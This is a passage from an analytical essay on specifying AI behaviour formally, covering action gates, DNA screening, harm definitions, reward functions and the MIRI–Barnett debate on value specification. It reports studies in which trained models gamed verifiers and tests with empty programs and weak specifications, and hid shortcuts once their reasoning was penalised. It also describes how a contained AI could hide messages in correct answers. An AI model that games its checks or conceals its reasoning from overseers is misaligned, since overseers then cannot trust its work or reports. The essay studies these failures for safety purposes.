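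Gates can also make an agent useless. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas and Nowroozi, 2026) describes a study in which a verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handle transactions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Unless an agent gives up when a gate blocks it, its specification needs to cover every unsafe route rather than just the obvious one.

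Someone also has to write the policy. *VeriGuard* (2025), another system for checking agents' actions, starts from safety specifications that people supply and leaves generating them to future work. Dantas and Nowroozi call specification the bottleneck and cite a benchmark on which language models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of ordinary-language descriptions into a formal planning language. The best agents can probably do better now, since Claude wrote defensible specifications for nearly all the small programs in CLEVER.

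### A screening system for DNA orders

Companies make DNA to order, and a screening system should refuse orders that could help someone produce a pathogen or a toxin. In one of their examples, Dalrymple and colleagues want an agent that can verify that a sequence's risk of harmful applications is below some limit, and that also accepts useful orders.

The first term that resists definition is "could help". Many harmless sequences could help somebody do harm in combination with others, and whether a new sequence is dangerous depends on biology that nobody fully understands. A list avoids the problem. If L is the set of sequences that a biosafety board has approved, the rule is:

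the machine makes s only if s ∈ L

This is as clean as the rule about files, and some supporters of guaranteed safety say it is all they have in mind. But the board still has to decide which sequences are safe, and the formula doesn't help with that. The rule also blocks every sequence the board hasn't seen, which would delay researchers who design new ones. A list of forbidden pathogens has the opposite weakness, since it lets through any danger that isn't on it.

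Other supporters suggest a rule based on how viruses infect people. The system would compare each protein that a sequence encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pair could let a virus into a cell. The rule would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work, but that is an acceptable loss for a rule that people can state. However, it covers only viruses that infect humans, so it would miss toxins and crop diseases. It might also miss some viruses, such as herpesviruses, that need several proteins working together to enter a cell, because it checks only one pair at a time.

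A rule about whether a new virus can enter cells needs only a reliable test of how proteins interact. Critics object that the only way to know what the virus would do to a person is to simulate a whole human body for years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. The objection would be decisive against a specification that required an exact prediction, which this rule does not. But nobody has a protein test with guaranteed accuracy either, and supporters admit that their plan is beyond current abilities.

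### An assistant that must not harm its users

The word "harm" is hard to define in a specification for an assistant. An accurate diagnosis can cause great distress, and advice to leave a job can cost somebody their income and still improve their life. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is a vague term with disputed cases. They add that whether advice turns out to be harmful may depend on many kinds of facts about the world, so the world model would have to be very detailed.

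A specification could instead require that the assistant never give advice it believes to be harmful. The world model could then be much simpler, but somebody would need a reliable way to find out what the assistant believes, and would still have to define "harm".

Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. For an assistant, that might be:

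P(harm | answer) − P(harm | no answer) ≤ ε

Even with a perfect definition of harm, this condition allows bad advice. Suppose a user with chest pain has a 10% chance of serious harm if the assistant doesn't answer. Telling the user to rest at home might reduce this to 9%, which meets the condition for any ε. Telling them to call an ambulance might reduce it to 2%. A doctor who told them to rest at home would be negligent, because people expect more from a doctor than advice that is better than no answer.

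People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but a formula has to contain a specific value for ε, the acceptable level of risk. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in AI regulation. The first is headed "Define the harms and acceptable risks".

Supporters of guaranteed safety mostly concede this case. They regard ordinary language as too open a domain for a formal safety specification, and they don't propose to build safe chatbots this way. In narrower domains, they would replace "harm" with a list of states that the system must avoid. For an electricity grid, these might be voltages and frequencies outside the limits engineers already use. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how many important tasks allow such a list. Supporters also point out that critics can at least inspect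 a formal definition and say exactly what is wrong with it.

The tasks do very differently on the five characteristics that Dodds associates with useful specifications. The table separates the two kinds of DNA screening, because they have little in common:

| | Files outside a folder | DNA on an approved list | Any harmful DNA | Harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematically clean | yes | yes | no | no |
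| Easy to reason about | yes, apart from shortcuts and scripts | yes | only through simpler rules, such as cell entry | no |
| Clear boundary | yes, at the operating system | yes, at the machine | no, since buyers can combine orders | no, since harm occurs later and elsewhere |
| Broad agreement | yes | on the rule, but perhaps not on the list | on the worst cases | no |
| Stable | yes, until the agent gets new tools | the rule is, but the list changes | no, since biology advances | no |

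### Whether people can model the world well enough

Critics object more generally that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, where harm happens. Companies have spent years and a lot of money on self-driving cars, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Critics expect the most worrying dangers from AI, which involve human bodies and minds, to be much harder to model than traffic.

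The usual reply is that a model has to be sound, not exact. A model is sound if every claim in it is true, even if it leaves out a lot. For example, a model that gives a machine's temperature only as "below 50 degrees" can be sound, and it may be enough to prove that the machine won't overheat.

Self-driving cars show what soundness can cost. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs

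20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres

to stop, ignoring the time it takes to react. Suppose the specification is that the car never hits a pedestrian. If the world model allows pedestrians to step out at any distance, it is sound, but no car moving at that speed can meet the specification. If the model assumes that they always step out at least 25 metres ahead, the proof goes through, but it no longer covers a child who runs out 10 metres ahead.

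A guarantee can be impossible under a cautious model and irrelevant under a less cautious one. Engineers can use probabilities to strike a compromise, but they need to know how often children run into the road, which varies by street. They may not even know which vehicles and people are nearby, because a car learns about its surroundings only through imperfect sensors.

Some of the difficulty disappears if people specify the whole car and not its parts. It is probably impossible to define formally what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. But "keep a minimum distance from every object" doesn't require the definition, and engineers can work out from it what the camera system must get right. (A car that follows this rule will also brake for a plastic bag.)

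Supporters would also add a monitor that compares the world with the model while the system runs and switches to a simple backup controller when they differ. The main controller then needs only a short-term guarantee that the backup could still take over safely. This works well when the backup has something safe to do, such as slowing down. But the monitor can check only what its sensors measure. At Warsaw the sensors correctly showed that the wheels weren't turning, and the software treated the plane as if it hadn't landed.

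Dalrymple and colleagues make a more ambitious argument that good models are possible. The most frightening scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could do only if accurate prediction were possible. But that doesn't mean people could read or check the model such a system uses. They themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest listing what people might do instead of predicting what they will do, which leads back to the problem with the pedestrians.

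Proponents of formal specification are more convincing when they point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. A million miles of test driving supports a claim about the next million only if other drivers keep behaving as they did before. A formal model at least makes its assumptions explicit, so people can dispute them.

Critics also predicted that AI would help with proofs long before it helped with models and specifications, and it now does help with proofs. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Those proofs are about programs, so the world model is mostly a description of a processor. No comparable result exists yet for a model of people or diseases.

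### Whether narrow guarantees are worth having

If people can specify only narrow properties, critics think formal specifications will miss the most important dangers. They compare the problem to landing on Mars. Engineers used formal methods to check the Perseverance rover's software, but about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would then reduce the chance of failure from roughly 50% to 40%, which is well worth having but far from a guarantee of landing.

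A fifth is probably too low when somebody is trying to make the system fail. Supporters argue that a complex system without a proof of security almost certainly has weaknesses, and that powerful AI will find them. Engineers ordinarily rely on most faults never mattering, which is unsafe when an opponent is searching for them. Ammann cites some evidence that proofs help. In HACMS, a DARPA programme, verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by a test team on real systems such as a helicopter.

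This is a good argument for verifying critical software, but it doesn't make the other specifications easier to write. An attacker can also target the proof's assumptions, as row-hammer attacks do with assumptions about memory. Ammann lists as unsolved the related problem of how people who receive a proof can know that it is about the system in front of them.

Some supporters go further and argue, from Gödel's completeness theorem, that any safety property a system really has must have a proof. But the theorem covers only properties that follow from the axioms describing the system. A program could search those axioms for a contradiction and delete the user's files if it found one. If the axioms are consistent, the program will never delete anything. But another of Gödel's theorems shows that consistent axioms that include basic arithmetic can't prove their own consistency, so they can't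 prove that this program is safe. Few engineers would write such a program, and for ordinary systems the work of producing a proof is a bigger obstacle than the possibility that none exists.

Using a gatekeeper to contain a hostile AI system also makes the specification harder to write. The system could hide a message in a correct answer. If the specification allows k answers, the choice among them can carry log₂ k bits, so 1,024 acceptable answers leave room for a 10-bit message. Supporters suggest requiring a proof that the answer is the only one that meets the specification, so the system can only give that answer or decline. But then the specification can't leave any choice open, and removing even some of the open choices in seL4's specification took a lot of work.

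### What carries over from software

The folder rule suggests that partial specifications will be practical to write for agents too. It takes one line, doesn't mention the language model, and would stay the same if the model became a thousand times larger. The experience with assumptions also carries over, and the best evidence comes from aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace all failures of modern aircraft to an earlier step, checking that the requirements deal with every hazard. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the requirements hadn't dealt properly with a fault in a single sensor.

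Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of critical systems into eight steps and find only three of them in the proposal for guaranteed safety: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements, and verifying the system. The missing steps include the three they consider most difficult and failure-prone, which are looking for hazards, checking that the requirements cover them, and making the overall case that the system is safe. If they are right, the proposal leaves out much of the work of producing a correct specification.

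Kernels and compilers also have an agreed interface, such as the fixed set of requests that seL4 accepts, but agents don't. An agent's tool calls are a partial substitute, and gates like the one in *NOMOS* use them. But an agent also affects the world through what people do after reading its messages, and nobody has a list of those effects. US regulators avoid a similar problem by certifying whole aircraft, engines and propellers. They approve software only as part of a specific function in a specific plane. By that standard, a general-purpose model can't have a safety specification of its own. Each company that uses the model would have to write a specification for its own application, and Bloomfield and Rushby think most of the analysis has to happen at that level.

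The requirements also change. A new safety measure can itself create hazards. For example, engineers who add a fire suppression system to an aircraft must then consider what happens if it fails. Aircraft requirements eventually stabilize because the design does, but companies keep giving their agents new tools. As with the new kind of capability in seL4, a small addition can undermine what people relied on before. After an agent gets access to email, the rule about the folder still holds, but the agent can now ask a colleague to delete the file.

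## What an optimiser does with gaps in a specification

A human assistant with an email account could also ask a colleague to delete the file, but most wouldn't, because they would understand why the user made the rule. Verified software relies on the same kind of understanding. IronFleet's specification didn't require exactly-once execution, but the program provided it because the programmers knew that servers should. Training a system to maximise a score gives it no such reason to provide a property the score omits, and pushes it to drop that property if doing so raises the score.

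### Reward functions as specifications

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores what the system does and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward function is a specification of what the developers want, and it can be very short. An example is "1 if the program passes every test, otherwise 0", although the tests are also part of the specification.

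The standard mathematical setting has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a policy π is the total reward it can expect:

J(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward R is called Markov if it depends only on the current state and action.

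A formal specification divides programs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so once a program satisfies it, no further optimisation is needed. A reward function instead ranks policies, and training keeps searching for ones that rank higher. Wayne's short specifications were sufficient only for implementers who act in good faith, but a reward function has to be sufficient for whatever policies the search might find.

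Current language models have learned a lot from human text about what people want. A compressor that returned its input unchanged would have satisfied the main theorem about lean-zip, but Claude wrote a real one. It is less clear how reliably models would still do what people want after heavy training on a score. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that such training can lead a model to treat safety rules as obstacles instead of as evidence of what people intend.

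### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

In some environments, some tasks have no correct reward function of the standard kind, called a Markov reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* for tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible histories.

A small example shows why. Suppose a robot visits the kitchen and then the hall, and turns the light on or off in each. The user wants exactly one light on and doesn't mind which. Let k₁ and k₀ be the rewards for turning the kitchen light on and off, and let h₁ and h₀ be the same for the hall. The two good policies score

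k₁ + h₀ and k₀ + h₁

and the two bad ones score

k₁ + h₁ and k₀ + h₀

Both good scores have to be higher than both bad scores. But the two good scores and the two bad scores have the same sum, k₁ + k₀ + h₁ + h₀, so this is impossible.

The problem disappears if the state in the hall also records what the robot did in the kitchen, since the reward can then be 1 for doing the opposite. Including the last move in the state similarly solves one of Abel and colleagues' examples, a robot that must always move in the same direction. The theorem therefore applies to rewards defined on a fixed description of the state. Rewards that depend on the whole history could express more, but the number of possible histories grows so fast that it isn't clear a system could learn from such rewards.

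The theorem also assumes a finite environment and policies that don't choose actions at random, and it doesn't cover whether a reward is easy to learn from. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends the analysis to tasks that people are more likely to care about, such as those with several objectives or a particular attitude to risk.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that takes an environment and a task, and either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But the designer must first define the task by specifying which policies are acceptable, and that is most of the work of specification. An environment with 20 states and three actions has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, policies. A task can also have a suitable reward in each of two environments without having one that works in both, which is a problem for an agent that people will use in many places.

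### A reward that omits something people value

Most bad rewards are bad for the simpler reason that they leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs, and the reward counts only some of the attributes.

Suppose a company's AI agent has 100 hours of computing time a week. It spends x hours answering customers and y hours checking the answers, so

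x + y = 100

The company values both, and each tenfold cut in either costs it the same amount:

V = log₁₀ x + log₁₀ y

The reward is just x, perhaps because answers are easy to count. If the agent starts with 20 hours of answering and keeps increasing its reward, this happens:

| Answering (x, the reward) | Checking (y) | Value to the company (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 3.20 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.40 |
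| 80 | 20 | 3.20 |
| 90 | 10 | 2.95 |
| 99 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 |

At first the reward and the value rise together, so the company has no reason to doubt the reward. After the halfway point the value falls. In the last row the agent has gained less than one hour of answering by giving up nine tenths of its remaining checking. V has no lower limit as y approaches zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens in general, under two conditions. For any level of value, however low, optimising a fixed reward that omits even one attribute eventually pushes the value below that level. The first condition is, roughly, that any change to the world, taken far enough, leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough to cause this loss.

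The result is weaker when these conditions fail. If the company requires at least 10 hours of checking, V can't fall below 2.95. If the value were √x + √y, it would fall only from 13.4 to 10. If answering and checking didn't compete for the same hours, the agent would have no reason to cut checking.

A reward that covers only one attribute can be worse than no reward, because the system takes resources from the attributes the reward leaves out. Partial specifications of programs don't usually cause this problem. Rust's guarantee of memory safety omits nearly everything people want from a browser, but satisfying it doesn't require making the browser worse.

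Rewarding the wrong thing can do as much harm as leaving out something that matters. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward function that gives a small reward for reaching a stage on the way to the goal. In its main example, the policy with the highest average reward stays at that stage and never reaches the goal, even though the goal has a much larger reward.

### How rarely a proxy is safe

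A reward that stands in for what people really want is called a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. Let J₁ be the true value of a policy and J₂ its value according to the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π′ to π then improves the score and makes the result worse.

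In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though two clean rooms are worth more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Under that condition, the proxy sometimes ranks a worse set of rooms equal to a better one, but never above it.

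This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic one day in ten and does nothing else has a proxy score and a true value of 0.1, while a robot that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. If every random policy is possible, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. The argument is short for policies that can toss a coin at the start and stick with the result. Suppose a proxy is unhackable and doesn't rank all policies equally. Then some policy A is best according to both rewards, and some policy Z is worst according to both. For any other policy π, following A with some probability α and Z otherwise gives the same true value as π, and doing so with some probability β gives the same proxy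 value. If α is less than β, following A with a probability halfway between them gives a higher true value than π but a lower proxy value, so the pair is hackable. The reverse happens if α is greater than β. So α and β must be equal for every policy, which means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

It doesn't help to consider only policies that score nearly the maximum or that rarely act at random. With a finite list of policies, there is always a safe proxy that differs from the true reward, but it may not be much simpler. In one tiny environment with four policies, a safe proxy can at most give two of them equal scores.

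Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will be hackable when judged against everything people value. That would make a safe reward about as hard to write as a complete account of human values. But they acknowledge that their definition of hackability is very strict. A dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable because it would give a low score to a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty, even though the robot would not discover that policy in training. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem shows that a proxy's form alone can't make it safe, so people have to find out what policies training with it produces.

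### Formal specifications as rewards

The experiments most relevant to formal specification use a program verifier to give the reward. *Re:Form* and a later project both used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and both had problems with weak specifications.

In *Re:Form* (2025), a model wrote specifications for existing programs and earned a reward when the verifier confirmed that the program met them. It learned to write specifications so weak that almost any program would satisfy them. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the specifications were given and the model wrote the programs. Where a specification was too weak, the model wrote a program that returned a constant or did nothing, and received the full reward. Each program did meet its specification, so the verifier was correct. Training had produced programs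 like Heiser's counting function, which ignores its input and still passes as a sort.

Tests have gaps too, and a larger study shows how far training can exploit them. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models for 500 steps on 1,461 hard programming problems. The reward came mainly from a test procedure that a program could pass without solving the problem. A stricter procedure checked the same programs, but its results didn't affect the training.

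In one version of the experiment, the instructions told the models how the tests could be fooled. All four models' pass rates on the lenient tests rose, while their pass rates on the strict tests stayed near zero. Instructions that prohibited cheating delayed and reduced it but didn't prevent it. In another version, the models had learned about the weaknesses from documents earlier in training, and they again came to exploit them. The study is good evidence that a written prohibition doesn't close a gap in the scoring. It is a poor guide to how often models exploit such gaps in ordinary training, because the researchers chose hard problems and made sure the models knew about the weaknesses.

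Training a model against a specification with gaps can make it worse at the intended task, but not every gap does harm. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports training one model against several deliberately weakened checkers, while an exact checker scored every attempt. After 150 steps with one weakened checker, that checker's score was 0.940, but the exact checker's score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One of the four kinds of gap tested did no harm.

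Learning to exploit a gap may also affect how a model behaves in other situations. Anthropic found in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks in training began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom followed this up at the UK AI Security Institute and found some of the same effect, which they report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

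### Tests that reject correct programs

A specification of success can also be too strict. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that companies used for years to compare models. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and it succeeds if the code passes hidden tests. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

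OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests, for example, imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't ask for. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

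The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. But it found faults in 82 of them, so at least 16% of the 500 problems are faulty, even after three experts had reviewed each one. That fits the errors researchers found in CLEVER's human-written specifications.

Such tests favour models that know what the testers had in mind. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a parameter with a particular name, and the model's reasoning showed it remembered the name from the software's release notes. Developers use similar tests as rewards in training, and training on tests with this flaw would reward models for guessing or remembering hidden details as well as for fixing faults.

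### Training that scores the reasoning

Developers can also score the wrong part of a model's output. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) on what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google analysed a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score) became 61% less common, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

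If the features fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, the shortcuts it didn't mention became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2). The pressure on the reasoning in effect specified that the model should write less about shortcuts, which it could do without taking fewer of them.

In a similar run where the reasoning was excluded from the scoring, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change, although two runs aren't much evidence. Such pressure is worse than an ordinary gap because it also hides the evidence people would use to find other gaps.

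### Limiting the optimisation

One reply is that people can stop optimising a reward early. The company in the example would have gained by stopping the agent at any point between 20 and 80 hours of answering. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same pattern with real models. The researchers trained models with either a weak grader, which agreed with a panel of reference models 76–82% of the time, or a strong one, which agreed 92% of the time. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end of training.

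To stop optimising at the right time, people need a measure of what they really want, like the separate medical test. If that measure were perfect, they could use it as the reward.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider forbidding the system from changing any attribute that the reward leaves out. Every gain in reward is then a real gain. In the example, this would freeze checking at 80 hours, and since the agent already uses all 100 hours, it couldn't improve anything. Forbidding changes to a large and unknown set of attributes is also hard. The rule against changing files outside one folder was practical because an operating system can list the files.

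### Using several checks

Developers can also use several independent checks, so that a bad solution has to pass all of them. Hu and colleagues found that having a model review the code before delivery reduced cheating, whether the reviewer was the model that wrote the code or a separate one. But separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

Independent checks protect less against a search than against accidents. Suppose three checks each independently miss 10% of bad solutions. Together they miss 0.1³, or one in a thousand. That is good enough for a team of programmers who make a few dozen mistakes. But if training produces a million bad solutions, about a thousand pass all three checks and earn the full reward, and training then makes similar solutions more common.

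*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a training method in which a separate audit can overrule the program verifier. The audit examines the finished program rather than the model's reasoning, because earlier research found that penalising the reasoning teaches models to hide their cheating. Google's training run supports that choice.

Another idea is to train a model to act in good faith before giving it a score to maximise. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers first trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to have a particular character, then rewarded it on programming tasks where it could cheat. The character training didn't prevent the cheating. Larger models or improved character training might do better.

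### Correcting the reward

The most promising reply is that nobody has to write the final reward at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can keep making progress by repeatedly changing which attributes the reward includes, so that it always covers the ones that matter most at the time. This requires a system that doesn't waste resources and that changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

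In the example, the company should reward answering until the agent spends 50 hours on it, and then change the reward. If the company reviews the reward after the agent has moved 30 hours from checking to answering, the split will be the best possible. If the agent moves 70 hours before the first review, the value will have fallen to 2.95, lower than at the start. The company must also be able to see how much checking the agent does, even though the reward doesn't count it.

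Recent experiments support this approach. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training against a faulty verifier raised a language model's score but made its answers less correct, and a correction based on audits reversed the decline. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser standard than Skalse and colleagues. It counts a reward as hackable only if the policy that maximises it is worse than a reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before training. By that standard, the repaired reward is provably safe. Though weaker, this guarantee is still useful, because most people would accept an imperfect reward that reliably makes things better.

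Correcting a reward is what Brooks called debugging the specification, and it takes ongoing work. People can correct only the faults they notice, and Google's model became harder to check as training went on.

### Malicious users and malicious implementers

Formal verification already deals with one kind of search for gaps. seL4's proof covers every sequence of requests a program can make to the kernel, so it holds for attackers as well as honest users. An AI agent running on seL4 that tries billions of requests can't make the kernel violate its specification unless it finds a false assumption about the hardware or a fault in the unverified code.

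The proof doesn't protect against an implementer who looks for gaps in the specification. Training a model to produce verified schedulers as quickly as possible would reward it for writing one that always chooses the idle thread, since that is easier to write and verify than the real one.

Closing such gaps makes a specification longer. About a third of IronFleet's specification requires its systems to keep making progress, which rules out a server that does nothing. A specification for a trained implementer would need a similar addition for every property that human programmers would supply without being asked.

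## Learning the goal from people instead of writing it formally

Language models may be able to supply many of those properties too, so some people think nobody needs to write a formal specification of what an AI should do. Developers can let a model learn what people want from examples, or give it written principles and rely on it to interpret them. Dalrymple and colleagues rank these methods near the bottom of their list for safety, but companies use them to set the goals of most current chatbots.

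### Training on preferences and on written principles

Preference training usually has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same request, and a person chooses the better one. Developers collect many such choices.
2. The developers train another model, the preference model, to give each answer a score r that fits these choices.
3. They train the original model to write answers that score highly.

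The usual formula for fitting the scores is

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If people prefer A three times out of four, for example, the two scores should differ by ln 3, or about 1.1.

The preference model serves as the specification, because training relies on it to judge answers that no person has seen. It is a reward function that developers fitted to examples instead of writing, so nobody can read it to find out what it requires. Its scores may also be unreliable for answers unlike the ones people compared. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Anthropic. The researchers wanted training examples in which an AI agent resists a temptation to misbehave, and tried choosing them by their preference model's scores. This worked even worse than a simple filter, and they think the preference model poorly represented how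 an agent should behave in such situations.

A constitution is a document that describes in ordinary language how a model should behave. Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's constitution to produce training data, with Claude doing most of the work:

1. They divided the constitution into sections, and Claude wrote difficult requests related to them, such as one from a user who has to settle a copyright dispute about AI-generated content.
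2. Claude reviewed each request and improved it.
3. Claude answered the request, with a prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution.
4. Claude reread the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit it better.
5. The researchers trained a model on the results.

Here the specification is the text together with Claude's interpretation of it. A model trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved in about 1% of a set of tests, compared with 19% for a model trained on Claude's original answers. So most of the benefit came from the rewriting step, in which Claude carefully applied the text to particular cases. People would have to do that work themselves if the model couldn't.

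### Barnett's argument

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, doubted that people could write down what they want. Soares warned in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, but that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". A later MIRI research agenda called a complete formal statement of people's intentions "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". MIRI, too, proposed having the machine learn what people want. The agenda compares this to recognising cats in pictures, where nobody can write the rule but a system can learn it from examples.

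*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argues that language models have made part of this problem much easier than MIRI expected. Barnett separates the problem of stating human values from the problem of making an AI act on them. Stating them requires a function that evaluates any outcome about as accurately as an ordinary person would. Barnett thinks GPT-4 came close to being such a function, because people could describe an outcome, ask whether it was good, and usually get a reasonable answer.

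Barnett doesn't claim that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand human values. An AI could understand them perfectly and still lie about them or refuse to answer, and then nobody could use its knowledge as a specification. GPT-4 impressed Barnett because it gave its judgements openly, in a form that people could use.

Barnett cites an essay about wishes by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, as evidence that MIRI thought the goal was hard to state. In the essay, someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a building, and the genie throws her out. The wish didn't mention her health or many other things the person cared about. Yudkowsky wrote that a finite message could describe all the judgements a person would make, but that it wouldn't be small.

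In a 2017 talk, Soares used an example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it keeps pouring until the room floods. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and explained that Mickey's objective had left out other things Mickey cared about, which in software terms is a specification error.

Barnett quotes Rob Bensinger, another MIRI writer, who acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised another person's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that had been true, people would have had very little time to use a machine's understanding of language to make it safe.

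### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thinks the difficulty is getting something into an AI's preferences rather than its predictions. The complexity of human values makes this harder because an unreliable process has more to get right. He compared GPT-4's good judgement to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. They might be useful if anyone could build the machine, but they don't bring it much closer.

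Bensinger doubted that a convenient source of moral judgements helps much by itself. He argued that a short program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and nobody thinks that would make a powerful AI safe. He wanted to know exactly how people would use GPT-4 to solve part of the problem. Others objected that someone on the phone would lack context and be too slow to consult on every decision, while a language model could be part of the AI and use everything it knows.

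Soares disagreed with Barnett that matching ordinary people's judgement is enough. He doesn't think they can directly state what is worth optimising for, at least in a form that would be safe to give a superintelligent optimiser. Questions such as how to get a woman in labour to hospital when the car has a flat tyre don't test the ability to do that. Soares recalls telling researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic around 2021 or 2022 that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. He expects trouble when a powerful system searches for the outcome that best fits GPT-4's concept of morality, because GPT-4 would then be a reward function and the system could exploit any gap in it.

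Both sides are partly right about what MIRI used to say. Barnett summarizes MIRI's position, in what he labels a caricature, as the view that pointing an AI at any chosen goal is 99% of the problem. Soares's figure in the discussion was "80%+", which leaves up to a fifth for choosing the right goal. Soares also pointed out that the abstract of his paper on value learning includes a warning that a machine might understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. That supports his account, but his sentence about a poor fit with the formal specification supports Barnett's. MIRI seems to have worried about both problems, and doesn't seem to have relied on AI failing to understand people.

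They also mean different things by "human values". Barnett means the judgements people make when asked. MIRI's writers often mean what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for much longer. GPT-4's answers are good evidence that a model can learn the judgements people already make, but weak evidence about what people would want after that reflection. Barnett thinks avoiding a catastrophe doesn't require this ideal, and quotes Yudkowsky saying he would settle for an AI that doesn't kill everyone.

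A year later Barnett restated the argument more simply. Language models usually do what the user meant, whereas around 2015 many people who worried about AI expected developers to give a system a goal that it would follow to the letter, with disastrous results.

This seems right about instructions. A current model given Mickey's order would be very unlikely to flood the room. But developers still train models with reward functions, and the old fear has come true there on a small scale. For example, one model earned full reward from a program verifier for programs that did nothing.

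### Why preferences may be harder to teach than facts

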